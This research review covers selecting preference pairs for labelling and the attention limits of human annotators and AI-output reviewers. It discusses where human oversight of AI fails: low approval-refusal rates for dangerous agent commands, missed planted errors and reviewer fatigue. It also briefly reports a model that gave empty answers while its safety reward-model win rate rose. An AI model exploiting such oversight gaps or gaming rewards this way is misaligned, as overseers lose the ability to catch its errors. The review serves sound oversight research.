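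Annotators also edited some of the chosen responses, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. Editing can turn two similar answers into a clear comparison, but a person has to write the edits. Meta's decision to discard some pairs shows what one large developer thought worthwhile. To test that decision, the company would have had to train a second model with those pairs included.

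### Selecting by the model's own margin

Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference, then trains the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference does:

margin = β × [log(P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen)) − log(P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected))]

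loss = −log σ(margin)

P is the probability that the model writes the response, P_ref is the same probability for the reference model, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can drift from the reference model. The margin works like the difference between two reward scores, so a DPO-trained model can also predict which of two new responses a judge will prefer.

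Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, used this predicted margin to decide which pairs to label. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with AI-rated answers, and had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. From the 28 possible pairs for each prompt, they took the one with the smallest margin, the one with the largest margin or a random one, and had a second model, PairRM, choose the winner. Training on the smallest margins worked best and training on the largest worst.

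They found the same pattern when they ranked pairs across all the prompts. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the model's win rate, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the rest raised it. Over three rounds of labelling and training, the model kept improving when the pairs had small margins, but with random pairs it improved at first and then got worse. Using more of the labels early also helped slightly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final model won 13.5% of comparisons with GPT-4's own answers when the batches shrank from round to round, and 12.1% when they grew.

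The pairs with the largest margins were not obvious, though. The model's prediction matched PairRM's choice on only 63.1% of them, compared with 55.0% of the pairs with the smallest margins. By the p(1−p) formula, a label at 63.1% carries only about 6% less information than one at 55.0%, too little to explain why one set of pairs helped and the other did harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to pairs it was already confident about. Response length may also have contributed, because the ranking of pairs across prompts changed considerably when they corrected for it.

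*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) gives a different reason to prefer small margins. In DPO, the size of the update from each label is proportional to 1 − σ(margin). This factor is 0.02 when the model already favours the chosen response by 4, 0.5 when the margin is zero, and 0.98 when the model favours the rejected response by 4. Calculating the margin requires knowing which response won, so the method can only select from pairs that are already labelled. It also prioritises pairs where the model most strongly favours the rejected response, some of which will be mislabelled.

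*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that finds the prompts where the model is least certain what to write, then labels the pairs with the largest predicted margins. The paper tries it on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models or versions of GPT-5 as judges. The table shows how often the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, beat its starting version on general instructions after training.

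| Judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the paper's 27 combinations of model, task and judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment did not test small margins, although its result is often taken as evidence against active selection in general. The result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' conclusion that choosing the largest margins is no better than choosing at random.

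Selection also lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. That is a large slowdown when a model supplies the labels, but it would matter much less with human annotators. The extra 172 seconds is less than half the time CH-Wang's annotators spent on a single comparison.

Win rates can mislead. In one run by Oh and colleagues, the small model Gemma-2B gave empty responses to all 16 sample prompts after training, while its win rate according to a safety reward model rose above 70%. Selecting pairs seemed to prevent some of these collapses. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the same reward model as judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected pairs. Each method had only three runs, and the runs with random pairs varied enormously.

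### Selecting by a judge's score

Pairs with large gaps appear much more useful for training when the gap is measured by a judge's scores instead of the model's own probabilities. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by the gap between the scores a language model had given the two responses, then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the model trained on the largest gaps did best and the one trained on the smallest did worst. The paper suggests that nearly identical responses make training unstable, and recommends starting with the clearer pairs.

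Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used human labels from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. They trained a reward model on all the pairs they had set aside for reward modelling, scored the same pairs with it, and kept those with the largest score gaps. They then trained a new reward model on the pairs they kept and used it to train a chat model. GPT-4 compared the chat model's answers with the responses that people had preferred in the dataset.

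| Model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The subsets contained between 40% and 90% of the pairs, and the table gives the best result for each method, which inflates the results for both. With 512 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points. The advantage of large gaps is still fairly convincing because it appears in all four rows. But it has limits, since Llama 2 did worse with the top 40% of pairs than with the top 60%, and Mistral did worse with the top 40% than with the top 50%.

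The filtered data made the reward models more confident but not noticeably better at picking the response that people preferred. Lin and colleagues count the added confidence as an improvement in "calibrated accuracy". It is unclear why more confident scores should produce a better chat model.

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If 70% of people prefer response A, a single label for A treats that 70% as 100%. The resulting error in the loss is (1 − p) × the score gap, where p is the share of people who prefer A. They conclude that the error is smallest when p is high, but their formula averages the two factors separately, as if they were unrelated. In an accurate reward model, the score gap grows with p. If p is 50%, the two scores should be equal and the error is zero. The error is largest when p is about 78%, so the argument doesn't show that the closest pairs are the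 most harmful.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. They collected responses from 30 models to UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts and compared several ways of choosing two responses per prompt for an AI judge to label. An ensemble of small networks predicted each response's quality and how uncertain that prediction was. They used each set of labelled pairs to train a chat model, with DPO, and a separate reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the improvement in points over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the chat model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

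| How the pair was chosen | Chat model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be good (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One likely good, one likely bad (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| A large Qwen model against a tiny one (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better chat model than training on 60,000 random pairs. This is the basis for the paper's reported reduction of up to five sixths in the number of pairs. DRTS beat random selection on all four benchmarks, but more than half of its lead came from AlpacaEval 2. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset.

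DeltaQwen used no judgements. It treated the response from the model with 32 billion parameters as better than the one from the model with 0.6 billion, and it produced the best chat model in the table. Obvious pairs can therefore be very useful for training even when human labels on them add almost nothing, because a developer can guess the winner without them.

### Loss functions that use preference strength

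Instead of discarding close pairs, a developer can keep them and give them less influence. The standard loss for a reward model ignores how strong the preference was, but two variants take it into account:

- Regular: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3 in HelpSteer2-Preference. The table shows the size of the push from one label when the gap is already two points.

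| Preference | Regular | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Better | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Much better | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The margin loss subtracts m points from the preferred response's lead in score, so training keeps pushing the scores apart after the regular loss would have nearly stopped. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times.

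Touvron and colleagues used a margin loss for Llama 2. The larger of the two margins they tried raised accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on near-ties fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. Average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 62.9%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

Wang and colleagues compared all three losses by training Llama 3.1 70B on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. On RewardBench, the scaled loss scored 92.7%, while the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5%. When they started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss again scored highest, at 93.7%, compared with 93.0% for the margin loss and 92.7% for the regular loss.

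The advantage almost disappeared in the DPO versions of the same losses, which scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 1.7 points each. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that used the best reward model, reached 57.6% from the same starting model, so the training method mattered far more than how the loss handled preference strength. Wang and colleagues removed every pair whose ratings averaged to zero, so their comparison can't show whether near-ties are worth keeping.

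### Training on ties

A forced choice between equivalent responses is arbitrary, but a vote for a tie is not. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a loss that can learn from such votes:

loss = −z log σ(gap) − (1 − z) log σ(−gap)

Here the gap is the first response's score minus the second's. The label z is 1 if the first response wins, 0 if the second wins and 0.5 for a tie. If the model gives the first response a 90% chance of winning, a tie pushes that prediction down with a force of 0.4. If the prediction is 50%, the tie has no effect. A tie therefore corrects the model when it wrongly predicts that one response will win.

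Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs each and varied the share of ties. A larger reward model simulated the human judgements. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because a model can satisfy every label by giving all responses the same score. Otherwise, the share of ties had little consistent effect on accuracy on RewardBench. On new pairs from the training dataset, training on a mixture with some ties gave slightly higher accuracy than training with none.

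Ties had a much clearer effect on overconfidence. Liu and colleagues measured how well each model's predictions matched the simulated judge's probabilities, using a loss where lower is better. Without ties, the Llama model scored 1.04 and the Gemma model 6.48, both worse than the 0.69 they would have scored by always predicting 50%. With 25% ties, their scores fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The effect matters to anyone who uses a reward model's confidence to decide which pairs people should judge.

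The total number of pairs stayed the same, so each tie took the place of a pair that had a winner. A developer who collects ties and then deletes them ends up with a smaller dataset. In a second simulation, giving the judge a tie option raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. These gains depend on tie votes being right on average, which may not hold if human annotators vote for a tie to avoid a difficult choice.

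### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from using the word "margin" for different things.

| Study | What measured the gap | Result for large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The model in training | Worse than random |
| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | No better than random |
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Scores from a language model | Better than small gaps |
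| Lin and colleagues | A reward model trained on the labels | Better than random |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward predictions learned from a judge | Better than random |

A large gap in a judge's scores suggests that one response is better, while a large gap in the trained model's own margin shows only that the model strongly favors one response, which may be the wrong one. A pair can therefore have a large gap by one measure and a small or reversed gap by the other, as with the summary that breaks a word limit. Both sets of experiments suggest that such a pair would be useful for training. The studies also differ in their models, prompts and judges, so the pattern in the table is only suggestive. A direct test would sort the same pairs by both measures and train on each combination.

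Even with one definition, no single cutoff suits every dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a form of DPO that gives less weight to pairs once their gap passes a threshold. On a dataset with mostly small gaps, a threshold at the 95th percentile worked well, but one at the 99.9th badly damaged the model, which began repeating itself. On a dataset with larger gaps, the 99.9th percentile worked better. A developer who borrows a cutoff from another project could easily discard the wrong pairs.

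Label noise is another likely cause. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of the human-labelled pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 matched the human labels 83% of the time and gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half of the pairs. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, it matched the human labels less than half the time and was consistent on fewer than 40% of the pairs. The close pairs in Yang and colleagues' experiment had no comparable noise, because PairRM both chose the winners and was the standard of correctness. Their result favouring small margins might therefore weaken or reverse with human labels.

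Collecting more labels on each close pair would reduce the noise, but it would take many. Lin and colleagues calculated that estimating an even split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, since Melikidze and colleagues also used an AI judge and found that close pairs did badly. They didn't measure how consistent that judge was on close pairs, though, so they can't rule noise out.

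The experiments also support the idea that DPO and reward models need different data. In Melikidze and colleagues' results, DeltaQwen was the best method in the table for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. InfoMax did worse than random selection for DPO but slightly better for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to variety, because DeltaQwen always compares the same two models, and a reward model has to score many kinds of responses. But large gaps are not bad for reward models in general, since DeltaUCB produced the best one. The training algorithm matters too. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, DeltaQwen did much worse than it did with DPO, while random selection did much better, though only on large datasets.

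There is less support for the view that selection helps little when the starting model is already strong. Oh and colleagues propose this to explain their results, but they tested only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues found that selection made a difference with 8-billion-parameter models, as did Melikidze and colleagues. The source of the responses may matter more. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Oh and colleagues could only choose between responses from the same model, which are likely to be more alike.

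### Paying for labels and discarding them

A developer who follows Llama 3's rule pays for close judgements and then discards them, which is why Liu and colleagues criticise the practice. Meta has not said what share of the Llama 3 labels it discarded, but HelpSteer2-Preference gives an idea of how large it could be. Excluding pairs dropped for wide disagreement, about 45% were labelled "better" or "much better", so the same rule would discard the other 55%. At a flat price per label, that would be about $275,000 of a $500,000 contract.

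If every pair takes equally long, annotators spend 55% of their time on labels that the developer never uses. If close pairs take five times as long as clear ones, they spend 86%. These figures are calculated from one dataset and don't measure Meta's spending. The waste would tend to grow as a model improves, since Llama 2's annotators reported many more near-ties in later batches.

The developer can recover some of that money after the fact, for example by treating close pairs as ties or by using the scaled loss. To avoid spending it, the developer has to predict which pairs people will find close. The model's own margin may be a poor guide. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model predicted the winner correctly only 63% of the time even for the pairs with the largest margins.

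## Whether routine cases crowd out hard ones

Easy judgements can harm oversight in two ways. They may displace hard cases, because labels, time and money spent on easy items can't be spent on hard ones. They may also make reviewers less attentive, and so worse at judging the hard cases that turn up in a long run of easy ones. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, an annotator who judges an obvious pair in five seconds loses almost no time on it, but may barely read the next pair after three hundred like it.

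### When easy items displace hard ones

How many hard comparisons the obvious ones displace depends on whether the oversight budget limits labels or annotators' hours. In the earlier invented example of 100 labels, 40 obvious pairs took a minute each and the other 60 took five minutes each. If a contract limits the number of labels, replacing the obvious pairs gives the developer 40 more judgements on harder ones. If it limits hours, replacing them frees 40 minutes, enough for only eight more judgements, an increase of 13%. If the obvious pairs had also taken five minutes each, the time saved would have covered 40 more, an increase of 67%.

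The developer gets the extra judgements only if the same people can do both kinds of work. A generalist who stops labelling obvious pairs can't use the time to decide whether a drug dose is safe for someone with kidney failure. The developer can still spend the savings on specialists, but they cost more. Saving ten hours of work at $15 an hour pays for an hour and a half at $100 an hour.

Whether routine cases crowd out hard ones also matters little when the problem is finding the hard ones. Anthropic at first overlooked its fourth cybersecurity incident because an automated search had left out the transcripts that contained it. Skipping the easy transcripts that the search did select would have saved time but not revealed the incident. In preference data, a developer who removes obvious pairs may replace them with pairs of equivalent responses, which can waste even more time.

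People may also have already cut the time they spend on routine items. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, found that participants adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the generated code. Removing items that already get so little scrutiny would free very little time.

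A literature search found no study that measured whether routine cases displace hard ones in AI annotation or review. A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same number of paid hours, remove the obvious pairs from one group's queue, and compare how many hard pairs each group judged correctly. Without such a test, displacement can only be estimated from label shares and labeling times, which are also uncertain.

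### Rare targets in the laboratory

The evidence on attention comes mostly from visual search, in which people look at one picture after another and report whether each contains a target. In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers proposed that people who keep correctly answering "no" start to give up each search sooner.

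In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff replied in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were hasty key presses. They had 20 people look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed by people without the key | Missed by people with the key, before corrections | After corrections |
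|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rare, people with the key took back more than half of their misses, so they must have realised just after answering that they had seen the tool. People without the key also slowed down by about a sixth of a second after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them about the mistake.

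In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, even after people corrected their mistakes. An experiment with ten people in each group could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size, so the data don't justify their conclusion that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct themselves.

Haste is probably not the whole explanation either, because slowing people down often doesn't help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person had not yet looked at. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to wandering attention instead, based on a study of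 60 people who searched for either common or rare targets.

People may also demand stronger evidence when targets are rare, which is often sensible. Suppose a certain command is ten times as likely to appear in a transcript with a real problem as in a harmless one. If half of all transcripts contain problems, a transcript with the command has a 91% chance of containing one. If only one in 100 does, the chance is 9%. A reviewer who ignores the command in the second case will usually be right, but will miss every problem whose only sign is the command. Paying closer attention wouldn't help the reviewer catch those problems, though being told to report weaker evidence might.

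### Tests with trained professionals

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result explained errors in radiology. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while people in the experiment took less than three seconds per picture. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which found that the rarity of disease had no significant effect on how accurately people detected it in medical images.

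Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see.

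The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, on 20% of healthy cases compared with 27% in the later session. That difference was not statistically significant, but it fits with their demanding stronger evidence when cancer was rare. The two settings differed in other ways too. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

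Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained screeners searched five sets of images. They did better on the fourth set, which had many banned objects, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where such objects were rare again.

People can also miss a rare kind of target even when they often see other kinds. In a phone game about airport screening, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A safety reviewer who regularly sees leaked passwords might therefore still overlook something rarer, such as an invented witness statement to the police.

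Not every test has found the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), people, even novices, did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare. The task may have been too easy, because they made few errors overall.

### Rare cases in training labels

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report the closest test in AI annotation in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. In a laboratory experiment, students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. Ten percent of the cells were cancerous, and students missed 51% of those on average. Taking the majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate further.

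Majority voting fails here because it helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If seven people each have an independent 60% chance of missing a particular cell, the majority will miss it 71% of the time. Paying three to five annotators for every item, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, does not correct a mistake that most of them make.

Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. One third of the images had known answers, and people learned whether they had got those right. Of the other images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images. When half of the known-answer images did, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The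 other images stayed the same, so the experiment shows how feedback affects attention and judgement but does not measure whether routine cases crowd out hard ones.

Safety review resembles searching pictures for rare targets because most of its verdicts are the same. Preference comparisons are much less similar, since an annotator who stops reading has no usual answer to give, though they might start picking the longer response. Pictures without a target were also not easy in the experiments, because people had to search the whole picture to be sure that nothing was there. The experiments therefore give little evidence about whether a run of obvious pairs makes annotators worse at hard ones.

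An automated filter should reduce this problem in safety review by raising the share of real problems in what people read. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, it raised that share from 0.2% to about 8%, which is still below the 10% at which students missed half of the cancerous cells. If reviewers missed 30% of the 18 problems the filter caught, they would miss five or six, compared with the two the filter missed. This is only an illustration, because a miss rate measured on pictures may not apply to someone spending ten minutes on a transcript.

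### People reviewing AI output

Anthropic's test of permission requests gives more direct evidence about AI oversight. Only 13.6% of testers refused a plainly dangerous command. According to Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, about 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout.

One would expect this drop if routine requests wear down people's attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so a long run of requests can explain only a small part of the failures. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to argue for making auto mode the default.

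Doctors can override computerised alerts about prescriptions. Override rates have the same weakness as approval rates for ordinary requests, because an override is a mistake only if the alert was right.

Other recent studies show that people miss errors in AI output, but they don't show that easy cases are the cause. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. This task is a good match for AI oversight, but the physicians may have missed errors because they were short of time or because the errors were hard to spot.

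*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors with large effects when they used the usual step-by-step log. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident. But it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a developer who measured only speed would have wrongly considered it a success.

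In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers who become less reliable as their workload grows, and found that sending them every action could be less safe than sending them fewer. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

### Checks, training and rest

Some easy comparisons are worth paying for, because developers can plant a few with known answers to find annotators who are not reading. Someone who chooses at random will get five obvious pairs right only about 3% of the time, so planting five in every 100 labels would catch most such people. But an annotator who skims and still gets 95% of obvious pairs right will pass all five checks 77% of the time. To catch that person, the developer needs hard pairs whose answers a specialist has already worked out.

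Airports in many countries run checks like these during normal work. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons and explosives to X-rays of passengers' real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and a screener whose monthly score is too low has to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest hospitals could audit radiologists by inserting test mammograms into their work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the output of AI agents.

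Planted items can also improve people's performance on real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in pictures, 10% of which contained a T. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 pictures with feedback to the 250 ordinary ones, either scattered throughout or in a single burst. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures and took about 8% longer to decide that a picture had none. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the planted pictures. Planting crude rule violations may therefore do little to help safety reviewers notice subtle ones.

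Planted items also have drawbacks. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed targets, and that the only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback. Those bursts also raised false alarms, and a safety team would have to investigate each one. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), inserting known cases led to no more cancer detections than having two people read each scan.

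Known answers also help correct labels afterwards. Some of the DiagnosUs participants gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the known-answer images to adjust each person's probabilities, then averaged nine people's estimates for each cell. In one set of labels, about 75% of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. They used the known answers again to correct the averages, which reduced misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Majority votes on yes-or-no answers had missed 28%.

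New annotators can also learn the rules on obvious items before they have to apply them to difficult ones. The argument that easy items give experienced annotators a rest is less convincing, because a paid break should be at least as restful and doesn't use up a label.

### The cost of a queue with only hard cases

Annotators can also stop reading carefully when every item is demanding. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) had six graduate students compare pairs of responses to coding questions and judge which would better suit a novice or an advanced developer. Each student judged 12 pairs in about an hour, choosing a winner on seven qualities and then overall. The students called the work "difficult" and "exhaustive" (probably meaning exhausting). Several said they sometimes skimmed parts of especially long responses and relied on rules of thumb.

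The researchers had made the task easier by excluding very long responses and pairs on which AI judges disagreed too much. Even so, agreement between the students fell from 94% on the original coding questions to 40% on longer versions written for a particular kind of user, though the 40% is based on only 24 overlapping judgements. The longer versions also asked for things that the students did not always understand or want, so fatigue may not be the main reason for the disagreement.

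The study had no comparison group with easy pairs mixed in, so it can't show whether easy pairs would have helped. But it suggests that developers should lower annotators' quotas when they remove obvious comparisons. In the 100-label example, replacing the 40 obvious pairs with hard ones raises the work from 340 minutes to 500. If annotators still have only 340 minutes, they will have to skim or leave about a third of the pairs unfinished.

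## Sending the uncertain comparisons to people

A developer who wants people to spend less time on obvious comparisons can have a model label those and send people the ones it is likely to get wrong. Several research teams report that this kind of selection cuts the number of human labels by around 90% or more. But most of these results come from experiments with simulated annotators, and the methods often changed other parts of training at the same time.

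### Looking for mistakes in a model's labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a method whose name is short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It has six steps:

1. A general language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair, using a short description of the task and of what makes a good response.
2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs.
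3. The developer subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and ranks the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the reward model strongly supports GPT-4o's label, and a negative gap means that it contradicts the label.
4. The developer flips the labels with the most negative gaps without asking anyone.
5. People label the pairs that come next in the ranking.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the better-supported AI labels, ranks the pairs again and repeats the process.

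A reward model can contradict its own training labels because it learns the pattern that most of them follow. Suppose GPT-4o prefers the more accurate summary in 950 pairs and the less accurate one in 50 similar pairs. The reward model will probably score the more accurate summary higher in all 1,000 pairs, so the 50 mislabelled pairs will have negative gaps.

To decide which labels to flip, Xu and colleagues estimate the gap at which the reward model begins to strongly support the labels, then use the negative of that gap as the cutoff. If strong support begins at a gap of 3, they flip the labels with gaps below −3. This can flip correct labels. Suppose GPT-4o usually favours longer answers but correctly picks a 45-word summary when the limit is 50 words. The reward model may give that label a gap below the cutoff, and the method would then flip it.

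Flipping labels helped more than it hurt in at least one large dataset. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues flipped labels that their automated checks had rejected and added those pairs to the training data. Their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%.

The table shows the accuracy of RLTHF's reward models on separate test pairs. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset, and TL;DR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The label counts are calculated from the dataset sizes.

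| Dataset | GPT-4o's labels alone | With RLTHF | Human labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% (about 9,700) |
| TL;DR | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% (about 6,500) |

Xu and colleagues concentrated these labels in a random quarter of each dataset, so the labels covered about a quarter of the pairs in that quarter. They then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. Training another reward model on those labels raised accuracy to 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

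### How much of RLTHF's gain came from selection

As a baseline, the researchers added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. They report that each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. This implies that random labels added about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR. Such small gains are not surprising, because GPT-4o mislabels about a quarter of the HH-RLHF pairs, so relabelling a random 6% corrects only about 1.5% of the labels.

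But besides selecting pairs, RLTHF also counts each human label four times in training and leaves out AI labels that the reward model doesn't support well enough. The paper describes the random baseline as a simple mixture of AI and human labels, without either step. In another experiment, which started with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the researchers removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed.

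| Version, after five rounds | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Selected human labels, but no repetition or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and filtering, the selected human labels improved accuracy by about one point, roughly as much as the random labels in the baseline. Repetition and filtering also improve the ranking that determines which pairs people see next, so the experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of selection. But the 15.9-fold figure compares the full method with a baseline that seems to lack both steps, so it probably overstates the effect of selection alone. A fairer test would repeat and filter the random labels the same way.

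Collecting the labels in rounds also helped. By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher than when the researchers collected them all at once.

The source of the "human" labels is a bigger problem. Xu and colleagues took them from the public datasets instead of having people label pairs for these experiments. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and flipped every label that it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

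After this change, every "human" label matched that reward model's choice. The simulated annotator was therefore a model trained on the entire dataset, and it was perfectly consistent even on the closest pairs. Real annotators would make more mistakes, especially because RLTHF sends them the pairs that are hardest to label. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original labels get mixed up with these hard pairs and can spread through later rounds.

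They justify the flipping by saying that the public labels were noisy. To test this, they trained chat models on the original and the flipped labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the responses. On HH-RLHF, the flipped labels raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR, the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which could be chance with about 4,000 test prompts. The HH-RLHF result is good evidence that flipping removed more errors from that dataset than it introduced, but it doesn't show that people could provide labels of that quality for the hardest pairs.

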